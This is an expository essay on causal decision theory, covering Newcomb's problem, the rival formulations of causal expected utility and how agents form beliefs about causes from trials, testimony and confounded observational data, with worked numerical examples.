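# Predicted and observed outcomes in causal decision theory

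## The question and the terms needed to answer it

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act whose effects she expects to be best, given her beliefs and desires. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks an act by how good the news would be if the agent learned that she had chosen it. The two theories rank acts the same way in most ordinary cases.

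An agent who wants to follow causal decision theory needs to predict what her acts would bring about. She does not need to have observed the results, and she could not have, because they do not exist when she chooses, and the results of the acts she rejects never will. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (written in 1972, published in 1980), which sketched the causal approach, describes deliberation as comparing what will happen if the agent performs some action with what would happen if the agent did something else instead. She can later observe at most one of these outcomes. She usually bases her predictions on earlier observations.

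An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, distinguishes judging a choice by its predicted outcome from judging it by its actual outcome. During a smallpox outbreak, a doctor recommends vaccinating an infant, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The infant dies. The recommendation was right given the doctor's information, though wrong given all the facts. Decision theorists are interested in the first sense of "right", since the doctor could use only that information.

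Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is what goes into the decision rule at the moment of choice. The second is how the agent acquired that input, which involves past observation. The third is what changes when she learns something new. Someone can consistently hold that a choice never requires the observed results of that very choice and that an agent with no history of observation would have very poor predictions to choose by.

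### Credence, utility and the decision rule

An example from the lecture notes illustrates most of the vocabulary. A forager finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. Eating it and leaving it are her *acts*. The species of the mushroom, which she cannot affect, is the *state*. The act and the state together determine the *outcome*, which is that she ends up satisfied, hungry or dead.

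Her *credence* in a proposition, written Cr, is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Suppose her credence is 0.8 that the mushroom is a paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap. Credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1.

*Utility*, written u, is a number for how much she values an outcome. Say that being satisfied has utility +1, being hungry −1 and being dead −100. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term to cover everything that motivates the agent, including moral commitments and concern for other people, so utility is not the same as money or pleasure. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may still be maximizing her utility.

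A *decision rule* turns credences and utilities into a choice. The standard rule is to maximize *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an act by the credence in the state that would produce it, add up the products, and choose an act with the highest total. For the forager the sums are

- eat: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2
- leave it: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

so she should leave the mushroom alone. Nobody has eaten anything to arrive at these figures. Nor could anyone observe an outcome worth −19.2, because eating the mushroom yields either +1 or −100. "Expected" here just means "averaged, with credences as the weights".

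Two agents can share all their credences and utilities and still choose differently if they follow different rules. A worst-case reasoner looks only at the worst outcome each act might have. Suppose she owns 100 sheep that will die without an antidote, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying even with it. In the worst case, all the sheep die whether or not she buys the antidote, so she sees no point in paying for it. An expected-utility maximizer with the same credences and utilities would buy it.

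That leaves learning. *Conditionalization* is the standard rule for revising credences. When an agent learns that E is true, and learns nothing else, her new credence in any proposition H should equal her old credence in H conditional on E:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

Suppose the forager has a test that identifies either species correctly 99% of the time, and the test indicates a paddy straw. Beforehand, her credence in getting that reading was 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. Her credence that the mushroom was a death cap and would give that reading was 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Her new credence that it is a death cap is therefore 0.002 / 0.794, or about 0.0025. The expected utility of eating it rises to about 0.75, compared with −1 for leaving it, so she should now eat it. Her credences have changed, but her utilities are the same and she is still maximizing expected utility.

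The utilities above are assigned to outcomes described in every respect the agent cares about. People also value things they describe less fully, and those values do depend on belief. For example, someone wants a hammer because she thinks it will let her hang a picture. Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its classical form, assigned a value to any proposition by averaging over the ways it could be true, weighted by credence. This value is the proposition's *desirability*, and it changes with the agent's credences even when her utilities stay the same.

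### Newcomb's problem

In the mushroom case, causal and evidential expected utility are equal because the forager's decision to eat is not evidence about the species. They differ when an act is evidence about a state it does not cause. Robert Nozick published the best-known example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or she may take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that nothing she does now will change the contents.

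| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) instead used a predictor who is right 90% of the time, which makes the arithmetic definite. The calculation requires that the predictor foresaw the choice of 90% of the people who take one box, and of 90% of those who take both. As Schmidtz and Wright note, crediting Isaac Levi, this does not follow from 90% of the predictor's forecasts coming true. If the predictor expects 10 of 100 players to take one box and 90 to take both, and nine in ten forecasts come true within each group, then 9 of the 10 take one box, but so do 9 of the 90. Only half of these 18 people find a million in the box. The usual version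 of the problem makes the stronger assumption that the predictor is reliable among the people who make each choice.

Assume also that the agent cares only about money and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by the credence in the state *conditional on the act*. Writing A for the act and K for the possible states,

evidential expected utility of A = sum over K of Cr(K | A) × u(A and K)

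The agent's credence that the opaque box is full is 0.9 on the supposition that she takes only that box, and 0.1 on the supposition that she takes both.

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,100 + 900 = 101,000

An evidential decision theorist takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. In 1974 Nozick reviewed readers' letters about the puzzle for Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Many of the readers had calculated that, at these stakes, one box has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

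The causal formula differs in one place. It uses the agent's plain credence in K, without conditioning on the act:

causal expected utility of A = sum over K of Cr(K) × u(A and K)

This makes sense only if each K is something that the act does not influence. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) defended a version of the theory in which each K is a *dependency hypothesis*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this is a complete description of which things that matter to the agent her present acts would causally affect, and how. (Other causal theorists use different formulas, which give the same answer here.) In Newcomb's problem, the agent has two dependency hypotheses to consider. If the box is full, taking it alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking it alone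 would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000.

Let q be her credence that the box is full.

- one box: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q
- both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

The expected payoff of taking both boxes is exactly 1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever q is. At q = 0.5, taking one box yields 500,000 and taking both yields 501,000. At q = 0.01, the totals are 10,000 and 11,000. The predictor's 90% record does not affect the comparison, because it bears on what the agent's choice would indicate about the box, which the causal calculation does not include.

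The record does matter to what she should believe afterwards. Once she has taken both boxes, but before she opens the opaque one, she should conditionalize on her choice and have a credence of 0.1 that the million is there. Stalnaker accepted this. He thought that someone who has just taken both boxes could rationally bet that she has missed the million, but that this gave her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since another choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box. Lewis similarly complained that in cases like this one the evidential rule amounts to a policy of "managing the news".

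### The dominance argument

One can also argue for taking both boxes without calculating expected utility. The opaque box is already either full or empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. Taking both therefore *dominates* taking one, meaning that it leads to a better outcome in every state.

But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. A student might argue that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she would have more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. She mistakenly treats passing as fixed, when studying would make it more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore needs states that are independent of the acts, and where it applies depends on what "independent" means.

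Schmidtz and Wright redraw the Newcomb table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken" to show how much depends on the choice of states. In this table, taking one box yields $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. If the predictor has a 90% chance of being correct, taking one box looks plainly better. But these columns are a poor choice if the aim is to find states the agent cannot influence. Suppose the $1,000,000 is in the box because the predictor forecast that she would take only that box. Her choice then determines whether the forecast is correct, but not whether the money is there.

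A defender of one-boxing can answer that the contents are not probabilistically independent of her choice either, since a full box is much more likely given that she takes only that box. Nozick had considered making probabilistic independence the test for using dominance, but he rejected it because of a case he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly pursuits. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father, so he signs up for baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career changes his estimate of who his father is without affecting who his father is. Nozick held that dominance requires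 that the acts do not *influence* the states.

He acknowledged that a parallel case with an obvious answer does not by itself settle the harder case, because whatever makes that case harder might also change its answer. Some people still find one-boxing obvious, partly because one-boxers tend to end up richer.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another argument for two-boxing that bears more directly on observation. Suppose the agent has a trustworthy friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box contains a million or nothing. The agent therefore knows, without anyone having to look, that taking both would get her more, even though she doesn't know what the box contains.

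Not every two-boxer relies on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle has counterexamples, and they defend taking both boxes on other grounds. The causal sum above does not use the principle as a premise, so their objection does not affect the calculation.

The sum does require the agent to be confident that her choice has no influence on the contents. Suppose she gives some small credence r to a further dependency hypothesis, on which the box fills or empties in response to what she does, perhaps through a hidden mechanism. On that hypothesis, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,000, so one box is better by $999,000. On the original hypotheses, taking both is better by $1,000. The two options are equally good when r × 999,000 = (1 − r) × 1,000, which gives r = 0.001. Anyone whose credence in such a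 mechanism is above one in a thousand should therefore take one box even by the causal rule. Schmidtz and Wright similarly conclude, without the calculation, that a player who cannot rule out that her choice influences the prediction has reason to take only the opaque box. Nozick stipulates that there is no such influence, but an actual player would need evidence that the box was not rigged.

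## How an act is evaluated from its predicted consequences

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can rank her two acts without estimating how likely the box is to be full, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way. Most decisions require such an estimate. For example, a patient may think a drug could either cure her or only make her feel sick, and whether she should take it depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is.

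### A worked example

Suppose there are two kinds of patient. In responders, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9. In everyone else, the chance of recovery is 0.3 with or without the drug. The patient's credence that she is a responder is 0.5. She assigns a value of 100 to recovery and −15 to the side effects, which she is sure to get if she takes the drug.

She first lists her acts, taking the drug and abstaining, and then the dependency hypotheses. If she is a responder, her chance of recovery would be 0.9 if she took the drug and 0.3 if she abstained. If she is not, it would be 0.3 either way. She gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5.

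Next she works out how good each act would be under each hypothesis. Recovering with side effects is worth 100 − 15 = 85, and having the side effects without recovering is worth −15. Finally, she multiplies each value by her credence in the corresponding hypothesis and adds up the results for each act.

| | Responder (credence 0.5) | Non-responder (credence 0.5) | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
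| Take the drug | 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × (−15) = 75 | 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × (−15) = 15 | 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 15 = 45 |
| Abstain | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30 |

She should take the drug. The 75 in the first cell is an average, because a responder has only a chance of recovering. When a dependency hypothesis leaves the outcome to chance, u(A and K) in the causal formula is the average utility of the outcomes that A might have under K.

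As in the mushroom case, the patient does not need to have observed any result of her own choice, although she may have based her forecasts on trials in other people.

She can also choose without being certain what the drug would do. If q is her credence that she is a responder, taking the drug scores 75q + 15(1 − q) = 15 + 60q, which is more than the 30 for abstaining whenever q is above 0.25. A patient who can say only that her chance of being a responder is between 0.3 and 0.9 therefore knows enough to choose. If she is unsure about the chances themselves, she can divide a hypothesis into several. For example, if she thinks a responder's chance of recovery on the drug is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, the average is 0.8. The first cell then falls from 75 to 65, and taking the drug scores 40, which is still better than abstaining.

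She also does not need a credence that she will take the drug, since no such number appears in the table. This assumes that her choosing the drug would not be evidence of which kind of patient she is. If it were, her credence that she is a responder would depend partly on how confident she was that she would choose it. Isaac Levi thought that a deliberating agent cannot have credences about her own choice.

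### Good decisions with bad results

Suppose she takes the drug, gets the side effects and does not recover. Her utility is −15, whereas abstaining would have given her at least 0. Her choice was still rational, as was the doctor's recommendation of the vaccine. The score of 45 already accounts for her credence before choosing that the drug would fail, which was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. Whether she should try a second dose is a separate question, because she now has new evidence.

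A rational agent can choose an act that she knows is not the best given all the facts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, uses the Miners Problem to make a related point. Miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is rising, and a rescuer can block one shaft or neither. Given all the facts, the best choice is to block the shaft the miners are in. But the rescuer doesn't know which shaft that is, and blocking the wrong one would be disastrous, so arguably she should block neither.

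Some people think that an act's actual result settles whether it was right. Rabinowicz's 1982 correspondence with David Lewis, published in *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009), includes an example. Someone accepts a bet on heads at five to one, and the fair coin lands tails. An act-utilitarian who judges acts by what really happens would say that accepting was wrong, however good the odds were. Rabinowicz agreed that the act's *actual* utility should reflect the loss, as if the chance of losing had been 1 all along. But the bettor doesn't know beforehand how the coin will land. For each unit staked, the average of the possible actual utilities, weighted by credence, is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, so the bettor should still accept. Rabinowicz noted that defining utility this way makes little difference to what agents should do, except in some peculiar cases.

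### Five ways to represent what would happen

The patient's calculation relies on claims about what would happen if she took each action. The philosophers who developed causal decision theory represented these claims in different ways.

Stalnaker's proposal, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978, uses credences in subjunctive conditionals. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, O would result". Then

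expected utility of A = sum over O of Cr(A □→ O) × u(O)

On Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if, among the possible situations in which the agent does A, O holds in the one most like the actual situation. The patient's credence is 0.6 that she would recover if she took the drug, and 0.4 that she would not. Taking it therefore scores 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × (−15) = 45, as before.

Ordinary conditionals are ambiguous. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes someone who faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and left with $1,000. On one reading, many people can accept that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen this and she would have got the million. On another, they can accept that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, so she would have got nothing. Causal decision theorists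 need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

Another difficulty is that there may be no fact about what would happen. Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The bettor would lose either $99 or $100, but how the coin would land is indeterminate, so perhaps it is neither true that she would lose $99 nor true that she would lose $100. Her credence in each of these outcomes, supposing she bet, is then zero, and so is the bet's expected utility. The theory therefore rates a terrible bet as equal to declining it. If recovery is a matter of chance in the same way, taking the drug and abstaining would both have an expected utility of zero.

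Brian Skyrms avoided this problem by separating the factors that the agent cannot influence from those she can. Let each K be a full specification of the relevant factors outside her influence, and let each C be a possible way for the factors within her influence to turn out. His formula is

expected utility of A = sum over K of Cr(K) × [sum over C of Cr(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

The patient's table has this form. K is her kind, which no choice of hers can change, and C is whether she recovers. The inner sum gives the number in each cell, and the outer sum combines the cells. The formula conditions on the act only once K is fixed, so an act's being evidence about K cannot raise or lower its expected utility.

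Unlike Skyrms, who wanted to do without unanalyzed conditionals, Lewis was happy to use them. He took each dependency hypothesis to consist of conditionals about chances, such as "if she took the drug, her chance of recovery would be 0.9, and if she abstained, it would be 0.3". This analysis requires a fact about what the chances would be, but not about whether she would recover. Lewis was less sure of it than of his main thesis that agents should maximize causal expected utility, however one analyzes the dependency hypotheses.

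Howard Sobel and James Joyce used a method called *imaging*, which starts from the agent's credences in possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. For each world W, including worlds in which she does not do A, one considers what might have happened there if she had done A. One then moves W's credence to the worlds that might have resulted, in proportion to how likely each would have been. If W_A(C) is how likely C would be if she did A in W, her imaged credence in C is

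Cr_A(C) = sum over W of Cr(W) × W_A(C)

She then uses these imaged credences to average the values of the worlds. In the drug example, the worlds where the patient is a responder have a total credence of 0.5. Imaging on taking the drug moves 0.45 of this to worlds where she takes it and recovers, and 0.05 to worlds where she takes it and does not recover. The other 0.5 likewise divides into 0.15 and 0.35. Recovery has a total credence of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, and taking the drug again scores 45.

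If responders were more likely to take the drug, conditionalizing on taking it would raise her credence that she was a responder. Imaging leaves that credence at 0.5, because taking the drug would not turn her into a responder.

The fifth approach uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Here arrows run to recovery from both the patient's kind and her taking the drug. There might also be an arrow from her kind to her taking the drug, if doctors urge it on patients who look like responders. To work out what would happen if she took it, one *intervenes* by setting the drug variable to "taken" and deleting any arrows that lead into it. Her credence that she is a responder stays at 0.5, so the probability of recovery given do(take) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes the procedure informally as imagining the universe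 as it will be at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. *Decision theory*, a forum post on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, describes them as a general method for calculating what would happen, but lists three plausible ways to set up the graph for an agent. The agent still needs some other basis for choosing the graph.

### Where the versions agree and where chance separates them

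All five versions gave the drug the same score. Lewis thought this was typical, and that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Armendt, who counted four versions in the early literature, agreed that they were similar in spirit but thought the differences were philosophically significant.

Gallow proves several results about when these formulas must agree. The conditional formula and Lewis's formula give the same answer if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and if the outcomes are described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Lewis's formula and imaging give the same answer if there is always a fact about what the chances would be, the imaging follows those chances, and the agent has no special information about how chance events will turn out. Dividing the hypotheses more finely also makes no difference to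 an act's score, provided that the act and the hypothesis together still fix the chances and the agent's credences follow those chances. Suppose the patient has credence 0.2 that she is a responder with blood type A and 0.3 that she is a responder with another type. If blood type does not affect recovery or anything else she cares about, the two responder hypotheses contribute 0.2 × 75 + 0.3 × 75 = 37.5 to the score of taking the drug, the same as 0.5 × 75.

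Joyce doubted that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. For example, he thought nothing about the actual world makes it reasonable to assign any particular chance that, if someone had one more child than she ever actually has, that child would become a dentist. Lewis's analysis needs a definite chance, but imaging does not. Joyce required only that the imaged credence in an outcome be at least the agent's expectation of the chance it would have, and at most 1 minus her expectation of the chance that it would fail to occur. These limits coincide when the chances are determinate. Otherwise, the imaged credence can fall anywhere between them.

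The versions can also give an act different values when an agent thinks she knows how a chance event will turn out. Rabinowicz describes an agent who is certain that an outcome has a chance of one half if she acts, but has a hunch that it will happen. Suppose the outcome is worth +1, its absence is worth −1, and her hunch puts her credence in it at 0.7 if she acts. Sobel's version uses the chance, so the act scores 0. Lewis's formula uses her credence conditional on the act and the hypothesis, so the act would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In his 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis set such cases aside. He didn't think the agent had to be irrational to be in one, but he had no firm view about what she should do.

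Lewis and Sobel also disagreed about conditionals. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and it will in fact land heads. Lewis was willing to say that it *would* land heads if tossed, even though the chance was only 50%. Sobel counted such a conditional as true only if the chance of the outcome was 100%. As Lewis pointed out, this disagreement does not affect their decision theories, because both theories use the chances in their calculations.

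Lewis's and Sobel's versions also differ on acts that the agent has ruled out. Lewis's formula conditions on A and K together, so it is undefined if she gives that combination a credence of zero. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never absolutely certain that she won't do A if K is true. His version therefore requires her to leave every act open, even though the formula never uses the act's probability as a weight. Sobel's version still applies when she has ruled out an act, because one can ask what the chances would be if she did it. Listwa (2018) argues in *The faulty signal problem* that the difference matters in principle. On his view, Lewis conditionalizes on the act and so still treats the agent as someone who produces evidence, as evidential decision theorists do, and only imaging makes the theory genuinely causal.

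### Whether the theory is really about effects

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that the guiding idea of causal decision theory is that agents should choose options that would have good outcomes if realized. In 2023 he argued that the usual slogan, to choose the act with the best expected effects, is not quite right, and he suggests calling the theory "counterfactual decision theory" instead.

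In one of his examples, as Gallow reports it, you want a window broken and don't care who breaks it. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that will certainly break it if you do nothing. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Say a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort is worth −1. Throwing then totals 9, while not throwing totals 10 because the window breaks anyway, so not throwing is better on all the versions above. If you counted only the results each act causes, throwing would still get 9, but not throwing would get 0.

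Gallow accepts the verdict but not the new name. He distinguishes causing a particular event from influencing *whether* something happens. Your throw would cause the breaking, and you could be blamed for it, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. He thinks "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence. He concedes that its founders sometimes wrote as if they meant the causing of particular events, partly because philosophers had not yet clearly separated the two relations. The slogan is harmless in most cases, since the agent can usually influence an act's effects.

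Hedden also argues that a properly causal theory would ignore the value of an act itself. Someone who likes walking gets what she wants by walking, but the walk does not cause itself. Gallow replies that the outcomes in the formula include the act. In his version of the case, you can walk or stay at home before dinner, and dessert will be cake or jello whatever you do. Walking with cake is worth 4, walking with jello and staying home with cake are each worth 2, and staying home with jello is worth 0. If your credence in each dessert is 0.5, walking scores 3 and staying home scores 1, and the difference of 2 comes entirely from the value of the walk.

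The remaining objection involves an agent who is almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She must take one of two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws together entail that she takes bet A.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

If she takes A, then Q is almost certainly true and she wins $1. If she takes B, then Q is false and she loses $1. Hedden argued that causal decision theory nevertheless forbids A, because she controls neither the initial state nor the laws, and B pays $9 more whether Q is true or false. Gallow replies that one cell of the table is impossible, since she cannot take B if the initial state and the laws entail that she takes A, so B is not better in every state. Lewis also required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every act, so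 Q is not a dependency hypothesis.

What the theory does recommend depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Suppose she takes B. On some accounts of conditionals, if she had taken A instead, the distant past would have been different in microscopic ways, Q would have been true, and she would have won $1. Causal decision theory then recommends A. On other accounts, the past would have been the same, and a tiny violation of the actual laws would have led her to take A. Q would still have been false, and she would have lost $10. On these accounts, if p is her credence that she will take A,

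- bet A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10
- bet B: −1

A is better only if p is above 9/11. The agent's credence in her own act matters here because it determines her credences in the two dependency hypotheses. Gallow warns against treating this as an obvious defect. If the agent is confident that she will take B and that she cannot influence the payouts, she is also confident that B pays $9 more than A would. By contrast, *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that bets with the same payoffs refute the theory because it recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

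Gallow points out that Hedden's version of the theory gives the same advice as Lewis's if both use the same conditionals. Renaming the theory would therefore not help with this case, and any mistake must lie in what those conditionals hold fixed.

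## Where beliefs about causes come from

Causal decision theory takes the agent's credences in dependency hypotheses as given and does not cover how she should form them. The patient in the drug example had a credence of 0.5 that she was a responder, but the formula would have worked equally well with 0.05. Yudkowsky complains that many academic discussions treat the probabilities of what would happen as "heaven-sent".

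The theorems that support expected utility do not determine which beliefs about causes an agent should have. Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had credences and utilities and maximized expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, prove a causal version for an agent who does not know which causal model governs her environment. She has credences over a family of causal models, which in effect serve as her dependency hypotheses. Someone with consistent but foolish beliefs about medicine can satisfy all the consistency conditions in theorems of this kind.

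An agent can base her beliefs about causes on her own earlier trials, other people's trials, theory, testimony, and observational data combined with causal assumptions. None of these requires her to have seen the result of the act she is now considering.

### Forecasts contingent on one's own action

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid builds his account of causal inference around an agent with a decision to make. His example is someone with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. She needs two forecasts of how long the headache would last, one if she took them and one if she didn't. Each forecast is a probability distribution, which Dawid calls *hypothetical* because it rests on the hypothesis that she performs the act. She then chooses the act whose distribution she prefers. Nothing else about causation enters the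 decision, and the "effect" of the aspirin is just a difference between the two distributions, such as the difference in average duration.

Dawid thinks "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most of what statisticians call causal inference. He also objects to calling these forecasts counterfactual. The agent has not acted yet, so neither hypothesis contradicts any known fact.

She can make both forecasts without any data. Suppose she thinks the average headache lasts either 30 or 60 minutes with aspirin, and either 50 or 90 minutes without it, and considers the two figures in each pair equally likely. Her expected durations are 45 and 70 minutes, so she should take the aspirin if she cares only about how long the headache lasts. Dawid shows that she needs only her uncertainty about each forecast separately, so it doesn't matter whether she thinks the uncertainties are linked,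 for instance because headaches that are long without aspirin are also long with it.

Data can improve on such guesses. Ideally she would find a large group of people like herself, with headaches like hers, give them aspirin, and use the distribution of their results as her forecast for taking it. A similar group without aspirin would supply her forecast for not taking it. Dawid makes "like herself" precise using Bruno de Finetti's notion of *exchangeability*. She must regard the treated people as interchangeable, so that swapping any two of their results would not change the probability she assigns to the whole set. She must also be willing to count herself as one of them, supposing she takes the aspirin.

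Whether she can do this depends on what she knows. If she thinks evening headaches last longer and knows who had one, she can no longer treat the people as interchangeable. If her own headache is unusually severe, she may have to look only at severe cases. She could also use her own past headaches instead of other people's, which might give a different forecast. Dawid concludes that there is no single "objective" distribution for her to discover, since the forecast depends partly on the group in which she places her own case.

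An agent can use theory to forecast the outcomes of acts that nobody has tried. An engineer can calculate that a footbridge would collapse under a loaded truck without driving one onto it. The agent can also rely on testimony, weighting another person's forecast by how far she trusts them. A pharmacist's advice about aspirin presumably rests ultimately on observations, but the patient need not have made them or even know what they were.

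### How raw records can mislead

Trials are expensive, and often all the agent has is a record of what people chose to do and what happened to them. Suppose that half of the patients with some illness have mild cases and half have severe ones. A remedy does nothing at all, but 80% of mild cases take it and only 20% of severe cases do. Mild cases recover 80% of the time and severe cases 20% of the time, whether or not they take it. Out of 1,000 patients, the record would look like this:

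| | Took the remedy | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 320 of 400 recovered | 80 of 100 recovered |
| Severe cases | 20 of 100 recovered | 80 of 400 recovered |
| All cases | 340 of 500 (0.68) | 160 of 500 (0.32) |

The people who took the remedy did better because most of them were mildly ill to begin with. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of taking the remedy and of recovering. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly think that the remedy more than doubled the chance of recovery.

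The solution is to compare patients of equal severity and then average the results using the proportions of mild and severe cases in the whole population. This is the *adjustment formula*:

P(recovery | do(take)) = sum over s of P(s) × P(recovery | take, s)

Here s is the level of severity. For takers, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and for non-takers it is the same.

The formula follows from the treatment of interventions in causal graphs. Arrows run from severity to taking the remedy and to recovery, and there may be another from the remedy to recovery. The probability that a patient has severity s, takes the remedy and recovers is then

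P(s) × P(take | s) × P(recovery | take, s)

An intervention deletes the arrow into "take", which removes the middle factor. Summing the product of the remaining factors over all levels of severity gives the adjustment formula. The raw recovery rate among takers averages the same recovery rates but weights them by P(s | take) instead of P(s). P(s | take) is 0.8 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones. Evidential and causal expected utility differ in the same way.

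With the values from the drug example (100 for recovery and −15 for side effects), the better choice depends on whether the raw or adjusted recovery rates are used as weights. On the raw rates, taking the remedy is better, scoring 0.68 × 100 − 15 = 53 against 32 for abstaining. On the adjusted rates, abstaining is better, scoring 50 against 35 for taking the remedy.

Adjusting for severity is legitimate only if, among equally ill patients, the remedy's own effect is the only link between taking it and recovering. The record must also include both takers and non-takers at each level of severity. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered anyway. If nobody recorded wealth or nutrition, adjusting for severity alone would still make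 the drug look more effective than it is. Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance, rather than the patient's wealth or health, decides who gets the drug.

Adjusting for every recorded variable isn't safe either. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but "mild" and "severe" become "low fever" and "high fever" on the third day of treatment. Suppose also that the remedy works by bringing the fever down, and that the patients who took it did not differ beforehand from those who did not. In this case the remedy does raise the chance of recovery from 0.32 to 0.68, and adjusting for fever would hide the benefit by comparing only patients with equal fevers. The two cases have identical records but call for different treatment because we believe that severity came before the choice of remedy, whereas fever was one of the remedy's effects.

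Dawid states the requirement without the arrows of a causal diagram. An agent can take her forecasts directly from observational data if patients who receive the treatment are equally likely to recover whether they chose it or someone imposed it. In the severity case, this is false of patients as a whole but true of patients who are equally ill.

### What passive data leave undetermined

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that a record of observations cannot reveal causes without assumptions, however large it is and however many variables it includes. The paper distinguishes three layers of questions. Associational questions are about how likely one thing is given that somebody observes another. Interventional questions are about what would happen if somebody did something. Counterfactual questions are about what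 would have happened, given what did happen, if somebody had acted differently.

One of their examples involves a record in which half the patients took a treatment, and half of each group recovered. Treatment and recovery are therefore statistically independent. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing. But suppose instead that there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| What the record shows | Would recover if treated | Would recover if untreated |
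|---|---|---|
| Treated, did not recover | No | No |
| Treated, recovered | Yes | Yes |
| Untreated, recovered | Yes | Yes |
| Untreated, did not recover | Yes | No |

This would produce the same record, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The two explanations differ only about what would have happened to the quarter of patients in the last row if they had taken the treatment, which nobody observed.

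Suppose an agent gives credence c to the second explanation and 1 − c to the first, and keeps the values of 100 and −15. Before she considers which kind of patient she might be, her probability of recovering if treated is 0.5 + 0.25c. Taking the treatment therefore scores 35 + 25c, and abstaining scores 50, so she should take it if c is above 0.6. A randomized trial would change c, but adding more patients to the passive record would not, because both explanations make every such record equally probable.

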